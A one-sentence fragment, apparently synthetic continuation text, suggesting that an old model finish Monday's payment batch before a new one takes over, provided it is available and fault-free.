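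It would be even simpler to let the old model finish Monday's batch before the new one starts, provided the old one is still available and has no fault that could affect the payments.
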